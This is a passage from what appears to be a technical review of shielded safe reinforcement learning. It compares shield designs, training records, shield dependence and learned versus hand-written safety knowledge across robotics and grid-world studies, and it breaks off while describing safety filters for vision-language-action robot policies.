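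Projection overrode the policy far more often than replacement did. For example, a trained SAC policy needed an override on 52% of steps with projection and 5% with replacement. Krasowski and colleagues explain that projection chooses an action on the edge of the safe set, which leaves the system with few safe actions at the next step. Several unsafe proposals in a row can shrink the choice to almost nothing. Small numerical errors also sometimes left projection's optimisation problem without a solution, so the shield still needed a fallback controller. Their version of masking for continuous actions rescales the policy's output to fit inside a box of safe actions. The box must have the same centre as the full range of actions, so it leaves out many safe actions when they lie mostly to one side.

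The next table compares the four records for four of the algorithms on the quadrotor, using a shield that substitutes random safe actions. Each cell gives the trained policy's reward and intervention rate.

| Algorithm | Naive | Penalty | Executed action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous (on-policy) | −0.39, 23% | −0.28, 10% | −0.43, 86% | −0.36, 41% |
| PPO, discrete (on-policy) | −0.13, 2% | −0.11, 0% | −0.42, 82% | −0.38, 32% |
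| TD3 (off-policy) | −0.19, 12% | −0.21, 13% | −0.18, 7% | −0.21, 6% |
| SAC (off-policy) | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.15, 5% | −0.16, 5% |

The results fit the theory. With the executed-action record, the PPO policies still proposed unsafe actions on more than 80% of steps after training. For TD3 and SAC, the choice of record made little difference.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend the penalty record where possible, because it gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides on average. Even a constant penalty helped. But a penalty may not be best for every task. In the moving-obstacle grid of Alshiekh and colleagues, the only shielded learner to find the best route had no penalty. A learner can also exploit a badly chosen penalty or avoid the task to escape it. The executed-action record isn't always suitable either, even for learners that can use old data, because Recovery RL used the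 naive record and rarely completed its task without it.

The unshielded quadrotor policies trained with continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC did badly, scoring between −0.86 and −0.90 with violation rates of about 95%. The unshielded discrete PPO policy matched the best shielded result for that algorithm, scoring −0.11 with no violations in the final test. For discrete PPO, the shield's advantage was that it made training safer.

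### Random replacements and designed fallbacks

On the quadrotor, substituting a random safe action worked at least as well as using a designed fallback controller in most cases. With the penalty record, the random action scored higher than the fallback for continuous PPO (−0.28 against −0.31), discrete PPO (−0.11 against −0.19) and SAC (−0.15 against −0.17), and slightly lower for TD3 (−0.21 against −0.20). The PPO scores varied by more than 0.1 between runs, so these differences don't establish that random actions are better, but they suggest that good learning doesn't require a designed fallback.

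When safe actions are hard to list, Krasowski and colleagues recommend a fallback with a penalty, which is simple to build and was among their best methods. They cite an energy management study by Ceusters and colleagues in which the fallback did better than random safe actions, so which works better probably depends on the task and the quality of the fallback.

### The value of actions the shield never allows

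Off-policy algorithms have a further problem that the choice of record does not solve. To update the value of an action, they add the reward to the estimated value of what the policy would do next. The target for the update is

y = r + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)]

where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and E[Q(s′, a′)] is the average value of the policy's possible actions in the next state s′. If some of these actions are unsafe, the shield will never execute them, so no experience can correct a wrong estimate of their value.

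Suppose the policy chooses actions A, B and C in the next state with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their estimated values are 10, 4 and 2. Action A is unsafe, and its value of 10 is a guess. The ordinary average is 7.4, mostly because of A. A guarded update removes A and rescales the other two probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25, so the average becomes 3.5. Masking does the same calculation for the current state.

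*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests how much guarded updates matter. Its agent learns Atari games from a fixed set of recorded play and 100,000 steps of its own. A projection shield, the Guardian, enforces a written rule about which actions are allowed. The agent stores the executed action and uses guarded updates. The table gives game scores for the full method, the method without guarded updates, and the method without any part of the Guardian.

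| Game | Full method | No guarded updates | No Guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 286 | 193 | 172 |
| Breakout | 562 | 416 | 434 |
| Crazy Climber | 124,632 | 108,962 | 102,264 |
| Freeway | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| James Bond | 1,276 | 932 | 862 |
| Q*bert | 17,464 | 13,478 | 13,867 |

Without guarded updates, scores fell by 13% to 33%. In Breakout and Q*bert, an agent whose shield corrected its actions but not its value updates did slightly worse than an agent with no shield. But in a separate comparison on five games, an agent with a mask applied only to executed actions beat the unshielded agent in all five, including Q*bert. Both experiments support using the safety rule in the value updates as well, though their results differ on whether a shield that corrects only actions is better than no shield. The table reports only scores, not how many violations each version committed.

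### Switching the shield off

A policy trained under a shield may come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, measured this by training 880 agents and testing them with the shield on and off.

Hamilton and colleagues designed the study partly in response to unfair comparisons in earlier work. When they tried to replicate published results with the original code, they found three kinds of bias in favour of the safe methods. Some studies started only the safe learners from easier positions. Some made the unshielded learners continue after a crash, so these learners also had to learn what to do in a situation from which no real machine could recover. Others tuned their own method's settings but left the baseline's at their defaults. Once Hamilton and colleagues corrected for these differences,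 almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared. They also criticise studies that report a single random seed, because researchers can then pick a lucky run.

The second bias may also affect the quadrotor comparison. The unshielded quadrotors had a violation rate of about 95%, so they probably left the safe region early and seldom returned. If so, they spent most of each episode on a harder problem than the shielded ones ever faced.

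Hamilton and colleagues used a pendulum task and a spacecraft docking task in two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions. The spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 metres from its target and has to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. Its speed limit falls as it approaches, from about 0.4 metres per second at 100 metres to 0.24 at 20 metres.

The docking experiments compared four kinds of run-time assurance. The shield either checked a precomputed safe region ("explicit") or simulated its fallback controller ("implicit"). To intervene, it either switched to the fallback controller or made the smallest change to the action that would keep the system safe. The pendulum experiments used only an implicit switching shield.

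The experiments compared up to five training set-ups: no shield, no shield but a penalty for violations, and a shield with one of three records (naive, penalty or executed-action). Across the PPO and SAC learning algorithms, this made 88 combinations, each run with ten random seeds. The table shows the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with the implicit switching shield.

| Training | Success, shield on | Success, shield off | Violations per run, shield off |
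|---|---|---|---|
| no shield, no penalty | 0.73 | 0.27 | 144 |
| no shield, penalty for violations | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1 |
| shield, naive record | 0.92 | 0.34 | 148 |
| shield, penalty record | 0.73 | 0.46 | 148 |
| shield, executed-action record | 0.02 | 0.00 | 90 |

The agents trained with the naive record docked in 92% of runs with the shield on, but in only 34% with it off. Without the shield, they also broke a speed limit on most steps. Hamilton and colleagues describe this as dependence on the shield, but agents trained with neither a shield nor a penalty showed a similar pattern. They succeeded in 27% of runs on their own and 73% once the researchers added a shield. The shield therefore probably kept the first group from learning about the speed limit, rather than teaching them a bad habit, and without it they flew much like agents that had never had any safety information.

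PPO failed on the pendulum when trained on the executed actions. With the shield off, the pendulum fell after an average of 65 of 200 steps. SAC also trained on the executed actions and learned the task well. This agrees with the quadrotor results.

### When removing the shield does no harm

On the pendulum, agents trained with the naive or penalty record succeeded every time, with or without the shield. The reward for keeping the pendulum upright already favoured the states that the shield protected, so the policy became safe by learning its task.

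In three-dimensional docking with the same kind of shield, turning the shield off also did not reduce success if training had included a penalty. Success was 0.89 with the shield on and 0.92 with it off. These agents had learned to fly within the limits, and the shield overrode them only once in about a thousand runs.

The penalty worked less well in two dimensions, probably because it was so small. Agents lost 0.001 points for each step with an override, compared with at least 0.1 for breaking the speed limit. With the shield on, the agents trained with the penalty had about 108 overrides per run, which lost them 0.11 points out of a total of about 2. They therefore gave up little reward by flying too fast and letting the shield slow the spacecraft down. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

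They conclude that explicit switching shields are best for training, since agents trained under them performed well and did not become dependent on them. They argue that a switching shield lets the agent explore more by intervening only at the last moment, while a shield that makes many small corrections restricts it near every boundary. The penalty for speeding may also explain the result. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained under the explicit switching shield with the naive record had 242 overrides per run and a return of −22.5 with the shield on. The overrides lowered the return by only 0.24 points, so most of the loss must have come from the speeding penalty. If this shield let agents exceed the limit, those trained with penalties would have received the larger speeding penalty as well, giving them a much stronger reason to slow down.

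An agent can also depend on a shield without this showing in its success rate. Agents trained with the naive record under this shield docked in 85% of runs with it on and 83% with it off. But with it off, they broke a limit 155 times per run on average, in runs that lasted about 230 steps.

### The unshielded agent with a penalty

Across the study, unshielded agents that trained with a penalty for violations were consistently among the best. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward matters more for the final policy than safe exploration does. They recommend a shield with the penalty record only if training itself must be safe. The unshielded agents still averaged about one violation per run in the final docking tests.

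Chance accounts for some of the differences between methods. For each of the four docking shields, the study includes a separate batch of ten agents trained without a shield. In two dimensions, these four batches had success rates of 0.68, 0.69, 0.76 and 0.93 with the shield off, so a gap of 0.2 between two training methods could be luck. The drop from 0.92 to 0.34 is much larger, and it compares the same agents with and without a shield.

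Hamilton and colleagues also conclude that PPO benefits more than SAC from training under a shield. The evidence for this is weaker, because SAC hardly ever docked in any set-up. The designers of the docking task had chosen its rewards with PPO in mind.

### Adding a shield only after training

If a shield in training does not improve the final policy, engineers could train without one and add it afterwards. *Transforming a Quadruped into a Guide Robot for the Visually Impaired* (Kim, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) compares training with a shield to adding one afterwards, in simulation. The four-legged robot leads a person by a rigid harness. At each step, the shield predicts the area that the robot and the person will sweep through and uses laser range readings to check whether it is clear. It then multiplies the probability of each unsafe action by a factor between 0 (ordinary masking) and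 1 (no shield).

The table shows the effect of using different factors in training. Each cell gives the share of test episodes without a collision and the average number of collisions per episode. All policies except those in the last row had full masking in the test.

| Factor in training | Ideal sensors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (full masking) | training diverged | training diverged |
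| 0.1 | 96%, 0.04 | 68%, 4.12 |
| 0.5 | 84%, 1.46 | 84%, 1.48 |
| 0.9 | 88%, 1.80 | 64%, 2.52 |
| 1 (no shield) | 92%, 1.40 | 72%, 3.16 |
| 1, and no shield in the test | 32%, 8.20 | 52%, 3.96 |

With ideal sensors, adding a shield to a policy trained without one raised the share of collision-free episodes from 32% to 92%. The best policy trained under a shield reached 96% and had far fewer collisions. With noisy sensors, the shield helped less, and a factor of 0.5 in training worked best. The results did not rise or fall steadily with the factor, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from using the shield during testing. Full masking made training fail altogether, and Kim and colleagues suggest giving unsafe actions a small probability during training to encourage exploration.

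### A controller that also chooses when to act

Training with a shield may be more useful when the task rewards the policy for going close to the limits. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to hold it before reading the sensors again. Longer intervals earn more reward because they save computing and communication, but the system becomes unstable if an interval is too long.

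Before each command, the shield uses a simplified model to predict the tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, the shield substitutes a standard linear controller and the shortest interval, and the agent loses 100 points. Haroon and colleagues then trained new agents without the override or its penalty. The table gives the average interval between actions over three seeds.

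| Task | With shield | Without shield |
|---|---|---|
| pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| cart-pole | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| quadrotor in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

The agents without a shield acted 1.27 to 1.84 times as often as those with one. They also had less control in two of the tasks, with a measure of how far the system strayed sideways nearly doubling on the cart-pole and tripling on the quadrotor. Haroon and colleagues argue that the shield lets an agent choose long intervals between actions during training, while an agent without one has to choose shorter intervals as a precaution.

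The experiment removed the override and the penalty together, so it can't separate their effects. A second comparison partly separates them. It replaced the override with a penalty based on the same prediction and adjusted the penalty's weight during training. These agents had intervals 21% to 52% shorter than the shielded ones, and up to 35% hard violations on the quadrotor. A penalty alone was much less effective here than in the docking study, possibly because a spacecraft loses little by docking slowly, while these controllers earned their extra reward by approaching the point of instability.

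The two studies also differ on which learning algorithm works better. In Haroon and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO reached an average interval of about 0.09 seconds, compared with 0.397 for the off-policy DQN. They suggest that on-policy algorithms such as PPO learn poorly from rare, very large penalties because they cannot replay those events from memory. The preference for PPO in the docking study may therefore reflect that study's rewards more than any general property of shields.

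Haroon and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time with SAC, on a quadrotor that moved in three dimensions and had 12 state variables. The shielded agent held its commands for 0.302 seconds on average and never triggered the shield in the tests. Training without the shield left the interval almost unchanged, at 0.310 seconds, but roughly doubled how far the quadrotor rolled. An agent with the adjustable penalty instead of an override reached 0.311 to 0.312 seconds with no hard violations, so it did as well as the shielded one on these two measures.

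The shield also had no safety proof in this task. Even at the shortest interval, the fallback controller was unstable in the simplified model, so an override might not have kept the quadrotor safe.

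## What hand-written knowledge adds, and when a baseline without it does as well

Most shields combine hand-written parts with parts learned from data. Even Recovery RL needs people to define what counts as a violation. Writing down safety knowledge takes expert time, so designers need to know what it adds and when an agent without it would do as well.

### A written rule over a learned model

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) write the rule by hand and learn the model. Their agent has to cross a slippery grid without entering a pit. The shield allows every action at first because there is no model yet. After every 1,000 training episodes, a program builds a model from all the runs recorded so far and uses it to compute a new shield.

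The program first arranges the runs as a tree in which runs that began the same way share a branch. It then merges points in the tree if a statistical test finds no difference between what happened after them. The result is a compact Markov decision process whose probabilities come from counts. If the agent moved right 20 times from one merged point and slipped 3 times, the model gives slipping a probability of 0.15. The shield looks two steps ahead and allows an action if its chance of avoiding the pits is at least 95% of the safest action's chance.

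Besides the rule, people also write a function that describes each position by its terrain and by which neighbouring cells contain pits. The shield can therefore apply what it learns from an accident in one place to every similar place, while the learner beneath it identifies each cell only by its coordinates. The designers must also decide how the model classifies actions the agent has never tried. During training it classifies them as harmless, because otherwise the agent could not explore. Tappler and colleagues propose classifying them as violations if the shield stays on after training.

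The agent has to fall into some pits before the shield can prevent further falls, so this method can't give an absolute guarantee.

### A learned switch to a hand-coded fallback

Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, write the fallback policy by hand and use reinforcement learning to decide when to switch to it. They simulate a six-rotor drone whose autopilot they treat as a black box. The fallback turns off the motors and opens a parachute. It then stays in control until the flight ends, so a false alarm ends the mission.

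At each step, the switch chooses "continue" or "deploy". Its reward is 0 while the drone stays inside its permitted airspace, −1 for leaving it and −α for deploying the parachute. The switch should deploy roughly when the chance of leaving the airspace if it doesn't is greater than α. Engineers can therefore adjust the balance between safety and completed missions by changing α alone.

The switch scores each action with a weighted sum of a few features: the drone's velocity, the direction and distance of the nearest boundary, the wind, and whether the parachute is open. Learning sets only the weights. A deep network could represent more complicated rules, but Lazarus and colleagues want a switch that engineers can understand and verify.

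Ordinary random exploration is unsuitable for training the switch, because training would almost never include a completed mission. If the switch picks a random action on 1% of steps, half of those picks open the parachute. The chance of completing a 1,000-step flight without a random deployment is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

The learned switch consistently did better than a hand-engineered one, although the fallback and the features were also hand-written. A switch trained this way lacks the Simplex safety proof. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) develops a learning method that can guarantee safety. In tests with aircraft models, this method also let the untrusted controller fly more of the time than existing methods did.

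### A learned correction to a hand-coded controller

In residual reinforcement learning, a network learns a correction to a fixed controller:

executed action = hand-coded action + learned correction

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) applies this to a robot arm that inserts parts. The hand-coded controller moves the arm toward the goal, with a command equal to the distance in each horizontal direction and 0.3 times the distance vertically. If the gripper is 2 mm too far right and 10 mm too high, the command is 2 units left and 3 units down. Adding a network correction of 0.5 right and 1 up makes the arm execute 1.5 left and 2 down.

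The algorithm in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (2018) records only the correction as the learner's action, which treats the hand-coded controller as part of the environment. The naive record for shields treats the shield the same way, by storing the action the learner proposed. Recording only the correction causes less trouble because the correction always affects what the robot does, whereas a shield may discard the proposed action.

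Silver, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Policy Learning*, tested learned corrections on six simulated manipulation tasks with difficulties such as noisy sensors and badly calibrated controllers. The corrections consistently and substantially improved on the initial controllers. They also made it possible to learn long tasks with rare rewards, on which reinforcement learning alone failed. The hand-coded controller only has to be good enough for the learner to find some reward.

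Later researchers have added corrections to networks trained on demonstrations. In *Res-HIL* (2026), people intervene where the base policy fails, and the robot learns corrections from those interventions.

A reasonable base controller reduces dangerous exploration, but adding a learned correction to it does not produce a shield. Unless the designer limits the size of the correction, the network can cancel a safe command, and no monitor will stop it.

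### Safety knowledge from earlier tasks

In *Learning Transferable Domain Priors for Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Karimpanal, Rana and colleagues (2019) try to make exploration safe without a hand-written constraint. Their agent has already learned several tasks in the same environment, each with a different goal. An action that was bad for all of them, such as walking into a wall, is probably bad for the next task too.

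For each earlier task, the method measures how much worse an action is than the best one in the same state:

w = |(Q(s, a) − Q_best(s)) / Q_best(s)|

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of action a in state s, and Q_best(s) is the value of the best action there. If these are 0.2 and 0.8, w is 0.75. The method averages w over the earlier tasks and multiplies the average by a measure of their agreement, which is 1 when all tasks give the same w. In one experiment, an action counted as undesirable if the product was above 0.35. With four tasks, an action with w = 0.75 in each scores 0.75. An action with w = 1 in one task and 0 in the other three scores only 0.23, which is below the threshold.

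From these labels, the agent learns a second value function, the safety prior, which also rates actions that lead to trouble later. If the agent proposes an exploratory action that the prior rates below average for the state, the method replaces it with a random better-rated one 95% of the time. According to Karimpanal and colleagues, this multiplies the probability of an unsafe exploratory action by

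1 − ρ(|A|C − U) / (|A| − U)

where |A| is the number of actions, U is the number of unsafe ones, C is the probability that the prior recognises an unsafe action and ρ is the probability of using the prior. With four actions, one of them unsafe, C = 0.9 and ρ = 0.95, the factor is about 0.18.

In a 21 × 24 grid, agents with the prior had fewer collisions and learned faster than the same algorithms without it. The prior also helped in two other environments, but the result from one of them, in which a simulated robot had to avoid 12 hazard zones, comes from only three trials. A learner with an explicit written constraint was much safer than the one with the prior, but it learned the task poorly.

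This method still relies on hand-written knowledge. In the grid, people wrote the rule against hitting obstacles into the rewards for the earlier tasks, as a penalty of 1 for each collision, and the agent learned the rule by colliding. The learned prior also depends on the obstacle layout. After the researchers added or removed some obstacles, the old prior was still a useful starting point for learning a new one. When they moved most obstacles two cells up and two cells right, it was slightly worse than starting from nothing.

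### Knowledge about useless actions

Safety knowledge can speed up learning just by leaving fewer actions to try. Ardon, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Inapplicable Actions Learning for Knowledge Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study this effect in tasks where no action is dangerous. They mask actions that would change nothing, such as walking into a wall or trying to open a door without the key.

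In two grid tasks, agents learned faster with a mask that removed all useless actions than with no knowledge of which actions were useless. The mask removed 36% of all state-action pairs in the first task, where the agent only had to walk to a goal. It removed 74% in the second, which also involved a key and a door, and the gain in learning speed was larger. Two tasks with five runs each can't establish a general rule, but the larger gain makes sense because an agent with more useless actions would waste more trials on them without the mask.

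The kind of knowledge mattered as well as the amount. In the first task, an agent given knowledge of when it could not move up or left learned faster than one given knowledge of when it could not move down or right. Ardon and colleagues had expected this, because the best route went only down and right.

They also trained a classifier to identify useless actions by comparing the state before and after each action. The classifier sped up learning without any written knowledge. In the key-and-door task, combining it with partial written knowledge worked better than either alone. In the first task, partial knowledge alone did as well as the combination, because learning the classifier took about as long as learning the task.

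A learned mask can also do harm. The agent normally ignored it on half the steps to expose the classifier's mistakes. In a maze task, when the agent ignored the mask on only 10% of steps, the classifier wrongly blocked useful actions and learning broke down. When the agent ignored it on 75% of steps, learning was slow.

### Where learned shields made a difference

Tappler and colleagues tested their learned shields on 24 grids, with eight sizes in each of three families. They trained shielded and unshielded agents 30 times on every grid, for 30,000 episodes each time. Both kinds of agent gained 100 points for reaching the goal and lost 100 for falling into a pit.

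In the "zigzag" family of grids, the straight route to the goal crosses slippery cells beside pits. On the three smallest grids, the shield made almost no difference. On the fourth, the shielded agents reached an average return above zero after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 15,000 for the unshielded agents. On the two largest, the unshielded agents could not reach the goal consistently by the end of training.

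The pattern was similar in the "walls" family, where walls and pits block the shortest paths. On the largest grid, the shielded agents learned to reach the goal consistently in all 30 repetitions after about 18,000 episodes, which the unshielded agents didn't do within 30,000.

In the "slippery shortcuts" family, the shield barely changed return or violations at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest this is because the pits are further from the best paths, so the agents find safe routes without help.

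In the three smallest walls grids, where the shield did not help, the final learned model had more states than the grid had cells. In the larger grids, the model had fewer states than the grid had cells, and the shield helped more as that difference grew. A shield can therefore learn about hazards faster than the agent does if a few descriptions cover many cells.

### Shielding under partial observability

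*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that can't see the whole state. Its shield keeps a list of every state the agent might be in. Suppose a robot is in cell 1 or 2 of a corridor, and a command to move right takes it one or two cells, so it could end up in cell 2, 3 or 4. The shield allows the command only if the robot could still stay safe and eventually reach its goal whichever of these cells it is in. The shield requires a model of which moves are possible, but not their probabilities.

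The table shows the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over six simulated tasks. Learning lasted 5,000 episodes, and an episode could contain at most one violation.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| no shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

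Phasing the shield out exposes the agent to occasional penalties while the shield still prevents most accidents. This may explain why these agents remained fairly safe without the shield, unlike the spacecraft agents, which trained without a penalty.

The shield usually made learning faster as well. In a maze of traps, an agent choosing random moves crashed after about 12 steps. With a shield, it still chose moves at random but reached the goal in about 47 steps on average.

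Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the list of possible states as an extra input. This helped, but less than a shield did. In the trap maze, an unshielded agent that received the list of actions the shield would have allowed did worse than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations. The same knowledge was more useful as an enforced rule than as an input the agent had to learn to use.

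In some conditions, the unshielded agent did about as well as the shielded one, or better. In one task, an agent had to reach an exit without being caught by a faster robot. Shielding barely improved the agent's reward because the shield mostly blocked moves with a very small chance of a collision, and another move was often just as good.

In another task, a rover had to cross a grid without running out of fuel. The shield made it turn back and recharge before it got stranded, so it sometimes needed several attempts. When episodes were very short, the unshielded rover did better, because it often reached the goal in under 13 steps by risking an empty tank, while the shielded one never reached it. This advantage faded as episodes got longer.

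When Carr and colleagues let the agents see the full state, the unshielded agents quickly learned the best policy in all six tasks. The shield's effect on final performance therefore depended on how hard the task was to learn without it.

### One safety rule written in two ways

*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) shows how much the wording of a specification can matter. Several robots share a grid and must never enter the same cell. They can't communicate, and each sees only the cells within a fixed distance and the rough direction of its target.

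Both of their shields require the next state to be free of collisions. The cautious shield permits only moves that are safe in every situation the robots might currently be in, so they often have to stand still. The other has a separate branch for each combination of observations, so a robot can disregard situations that contradict what it sees. The table shows how often robots that chose random permitted moves collided or reached all their targets on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. A shield failure means the shield had no move that was guaranteed to be safe.

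| Robots and viewing distance | Shield | Collision | Shield failure | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two | none | 72.7% | 0% | 27.3% |
| two, 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 5.5% |
| two, 1 cell | branching | 0% | 0% | 90.6% |
| two, 0 cells | cautious | 0% | 0% | 4.6% |
| two, 0 cells | branching | 0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| three, 1 cell | none | 96.9% | 0% | 3.1% |
| three, 1 cell | cautious | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
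| three, 1 cell | branching | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |

With two robots that could see one cell away, rewriting the rule raised the success rate from 5.5% to 90.6% without causing any collisions. Unshielded robots reached their targets more often than robots under the cautious shield, but collided in most runs.

Yang and Yoshida then trained policies for two robots on a 3 × 3 grid. Policies under the cautious shield did only slightly better than random moves under the same shield, because it left them so few moves to choose from. The branching shield gave the best results, whether the researchers used it during training or added it afterwards. An unshielded policy trained with a collision penalty collided less and less as it learned, but never stopped completely. It also reached its targets slightly less often than an unshielded policy trained without the penalty.

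Written knowledge can make up for missing sensors. In a small example with two robots that see nothing, Yang and Yoshida wrote a sequence of three safe arrangements that takes both robots to their targets. A model checker confirmed that the resulting shields never fail or allow a collision.

### Knowledge for safety and knowledge for the task

Some written constraints make an agent safer, while others make its task easier to learn. *Safe-To-Explore State Spaces* (Lundell, Krug and colleagues, 2018) adds constraints one at a time to a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target near an obstacle. At each moment, the software first finds joint speeds that satisfy the most important constraint, such as avoiding the obstacle. Among those, it chooses the speeds that best match the learned policy's output.

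| Written knowledge | Trials with a collision | Trials in which the arm learned the task |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| avoid the obstacle | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| avoid the obstacle and keep the hand on a plane | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The rule about the obstacle prevented collisions but did not help the arm learn to reach the target. The second constraint restricted the search to a plane, which reduced it from three dimensions to two and cut the number of policy parameters from 747 to 98. With this constraint, the arm needed 84.4 attempts on average. However, the researchers also lowered the initial exploration setting from 4 to 0.001, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

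A real robot arm with even more constraints learned to grasp a box after an average of 16.3 attempts and an irregular toy after 39. It succeeded in all ten trials with each object, but the experiment did not include a robot with less hand-written knowledge for comparison.

### When an uninformed baseline does as well

A baseline without hand-written knowledge may seem to do as well only because the measure leaves out violations. If Lundell and colleagues had reported only whether the arm learned to reach its target, the first two versions would have looked identical. In Pranger and Könighofer's example, an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava. The unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. The learners without an instinct network showed a similar pattern.

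A shield can also be unnecessary when hazards are far from good paths, as in the slippery shortcuts grids. The slippery cells in the walls grids are also far from the best route, yet shields helped a great deal on the larger grids. Pits in those grids block the shortest paths, so an agent that is still exploring is likely to fall into one. Since a fall ends the episode, an agent that keeps falling seldom discovers the reward. A designer deciding whether to add a shield is therefore better off estimating how often an agent early in training will hit a hazard before it reaches the goal than measuring how far hazards are from good paths.

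Agents can learn from a penalty the same rule that a shield enforces, as the spacecraft agents did, but a penalty is less reliable when the goal is hard to find. The unshielded agents in the large zigzag grids lost 100 points for every fall and still failed to reach the goal consistently.

More training closes some gaps, as it did in the water tank experiment. The unshielded agents in the largest grids might also have caught up if training had continued past 30,000 episodes. Extra training is less likely to help an agent that has settled on a poor policy. In one task studied by Carr and colleagues, the unshielded agent learned to hide in a corner from patrolling robots. It scored about −100, while the best possible score was 991.

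The informed agent may also do no better than the baseline because its knowledge is redundant or too cautious. Redundant knowledge wastes the designer's time but does little other harm, while excessive caution can make the agent worse than the baseline, as it did for the rover with short episodes. Yang and Yoshida ran random actions under the same shield as the trained policy, which is a useful check. If the trained policy barely beats random actions, either the shield is too strict or the policy has learned very little.

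### Why a few runs cannot show equality

When two agents have similar results, the experiment may be too small to detect a real difference between them. A significance test measures how surprising the observed difference would be if the true difference were zero. With few runs, the test can miss even a large true difference.

The robot arm, for example, collided in 4 of 10 trials without the obstacle rule and in none with it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.09, so the difference is not significant at the usual 0.05 cut-off, even though one version of the software was designed to rule out collisions and the other did nothing to prevent them.

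To show that two agents are about equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, say 5 percentage points in success rate, and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the true difference. If the whole interval lies between −5 and +5 points, they can conclude that the agents are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as running two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each limit.

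Suppose two agents' average success rates differ by 1 point, and each agent's rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. With five runs per agent, the confidence interval for the difference is about −11 to +13 points, so either agent could be much better than the other. With 50 runs per agent, it is about −2 to +4 points, which is narrow enough to rule out a large difference. These must be separate training runs, because testing one trained policy for thousands of episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

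Tappler and colleagues ran 30 repetitions, which are therefore much better evidence of a match than five would be. They reported no equivalence test, but a large difference is unlikely in the slippery shortcuts grids, where even the best and worst runs were close to the average.

For safety, researchers usually need to test only whether the uninformed agent has more violations than the informed one by more than an acceptable margin. This is difficult when violations are rare. If an agent has no violations in n independent test episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its violation rate is about 3/n. So 100 episodes without a violation are compatible with a rate of 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

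## Safety filters on pretrained robot policies

In most of the simulations so far, the shield read the positions of hazards directly from the simulator, but a robot in a kitchen has to find them with its cameras. Its task policy may also be a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns images and a written instruction, such as "put the sponge into the basket", into motion. Developers build these models by taking a network trained on images and text and training it further on recordings of people operating robots. Two of them appear below, π0.5 from Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.5 from Nvidia.

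A pretrained robot policy imitates recorded demonstrations, so it learns to go around obstacles only if the demonstrators did. Retraining it for safety takes carefully labelled data and a lot of computing. Adding a safety rule to the instruction takes fewer resources but is unreliable. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that a written safety constraint can have little effect on the model's actions.

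A shield, or safety filter, leaves the network unchanged, but it has to detect hazards from images quickly. In one set-up, π0.5 takes about a quarter of a second to produce a chunk of eight motions, which the robot then carries out without replanning. Someone's hand can enter the workspace in the meantime, so the shield needs to check each motion, not just each chunk.

### Telling the target from the obstacles

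A geometric shield represents the gripper and the objects around it as simple solids and keeps them apart with a control barrier function. It can't keep the gripper away from everything, because the robot has to touch the object it is meant to pick up. An earlier shield called VLSA uses a separate vision-language model to identify the object the robot is most likely to hit. The model is too slow to run again during the motion, so VLSA runs it once at the start and misses any later movement of the obstacle.

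In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read the target from the task policy itself. π0.5 divides each image into a grid of patches, and components called attention heads determine how much weight each patch gets when the network computes the next motions. Park and colleagues recorded every head during four runs and chose the one that gave the most weight to the object the robot was approaching or, once the robot held something, to the place where that object had to go.

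At each step, the shield adds up this head's weights over the patches each object covers in several recent frames, then divides by the object's area in the image. Suppose a plate covers 4,000 pixels and has a total weight of 0.30, while a cup covers 1,000 pixels and has a weight of 0.15. The cup has twice the weight per pixel, so the shield takes it as the target and treats everything else as an obstacle. Without the division, the shield would favor large or nearby objects simply because they cover more patches. If the top two objects' weights per pixel are too close to choose between them, the shield treats everything as an obstacle.

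The shield encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and computes a safety margin for each obstacle:

h = n · (c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

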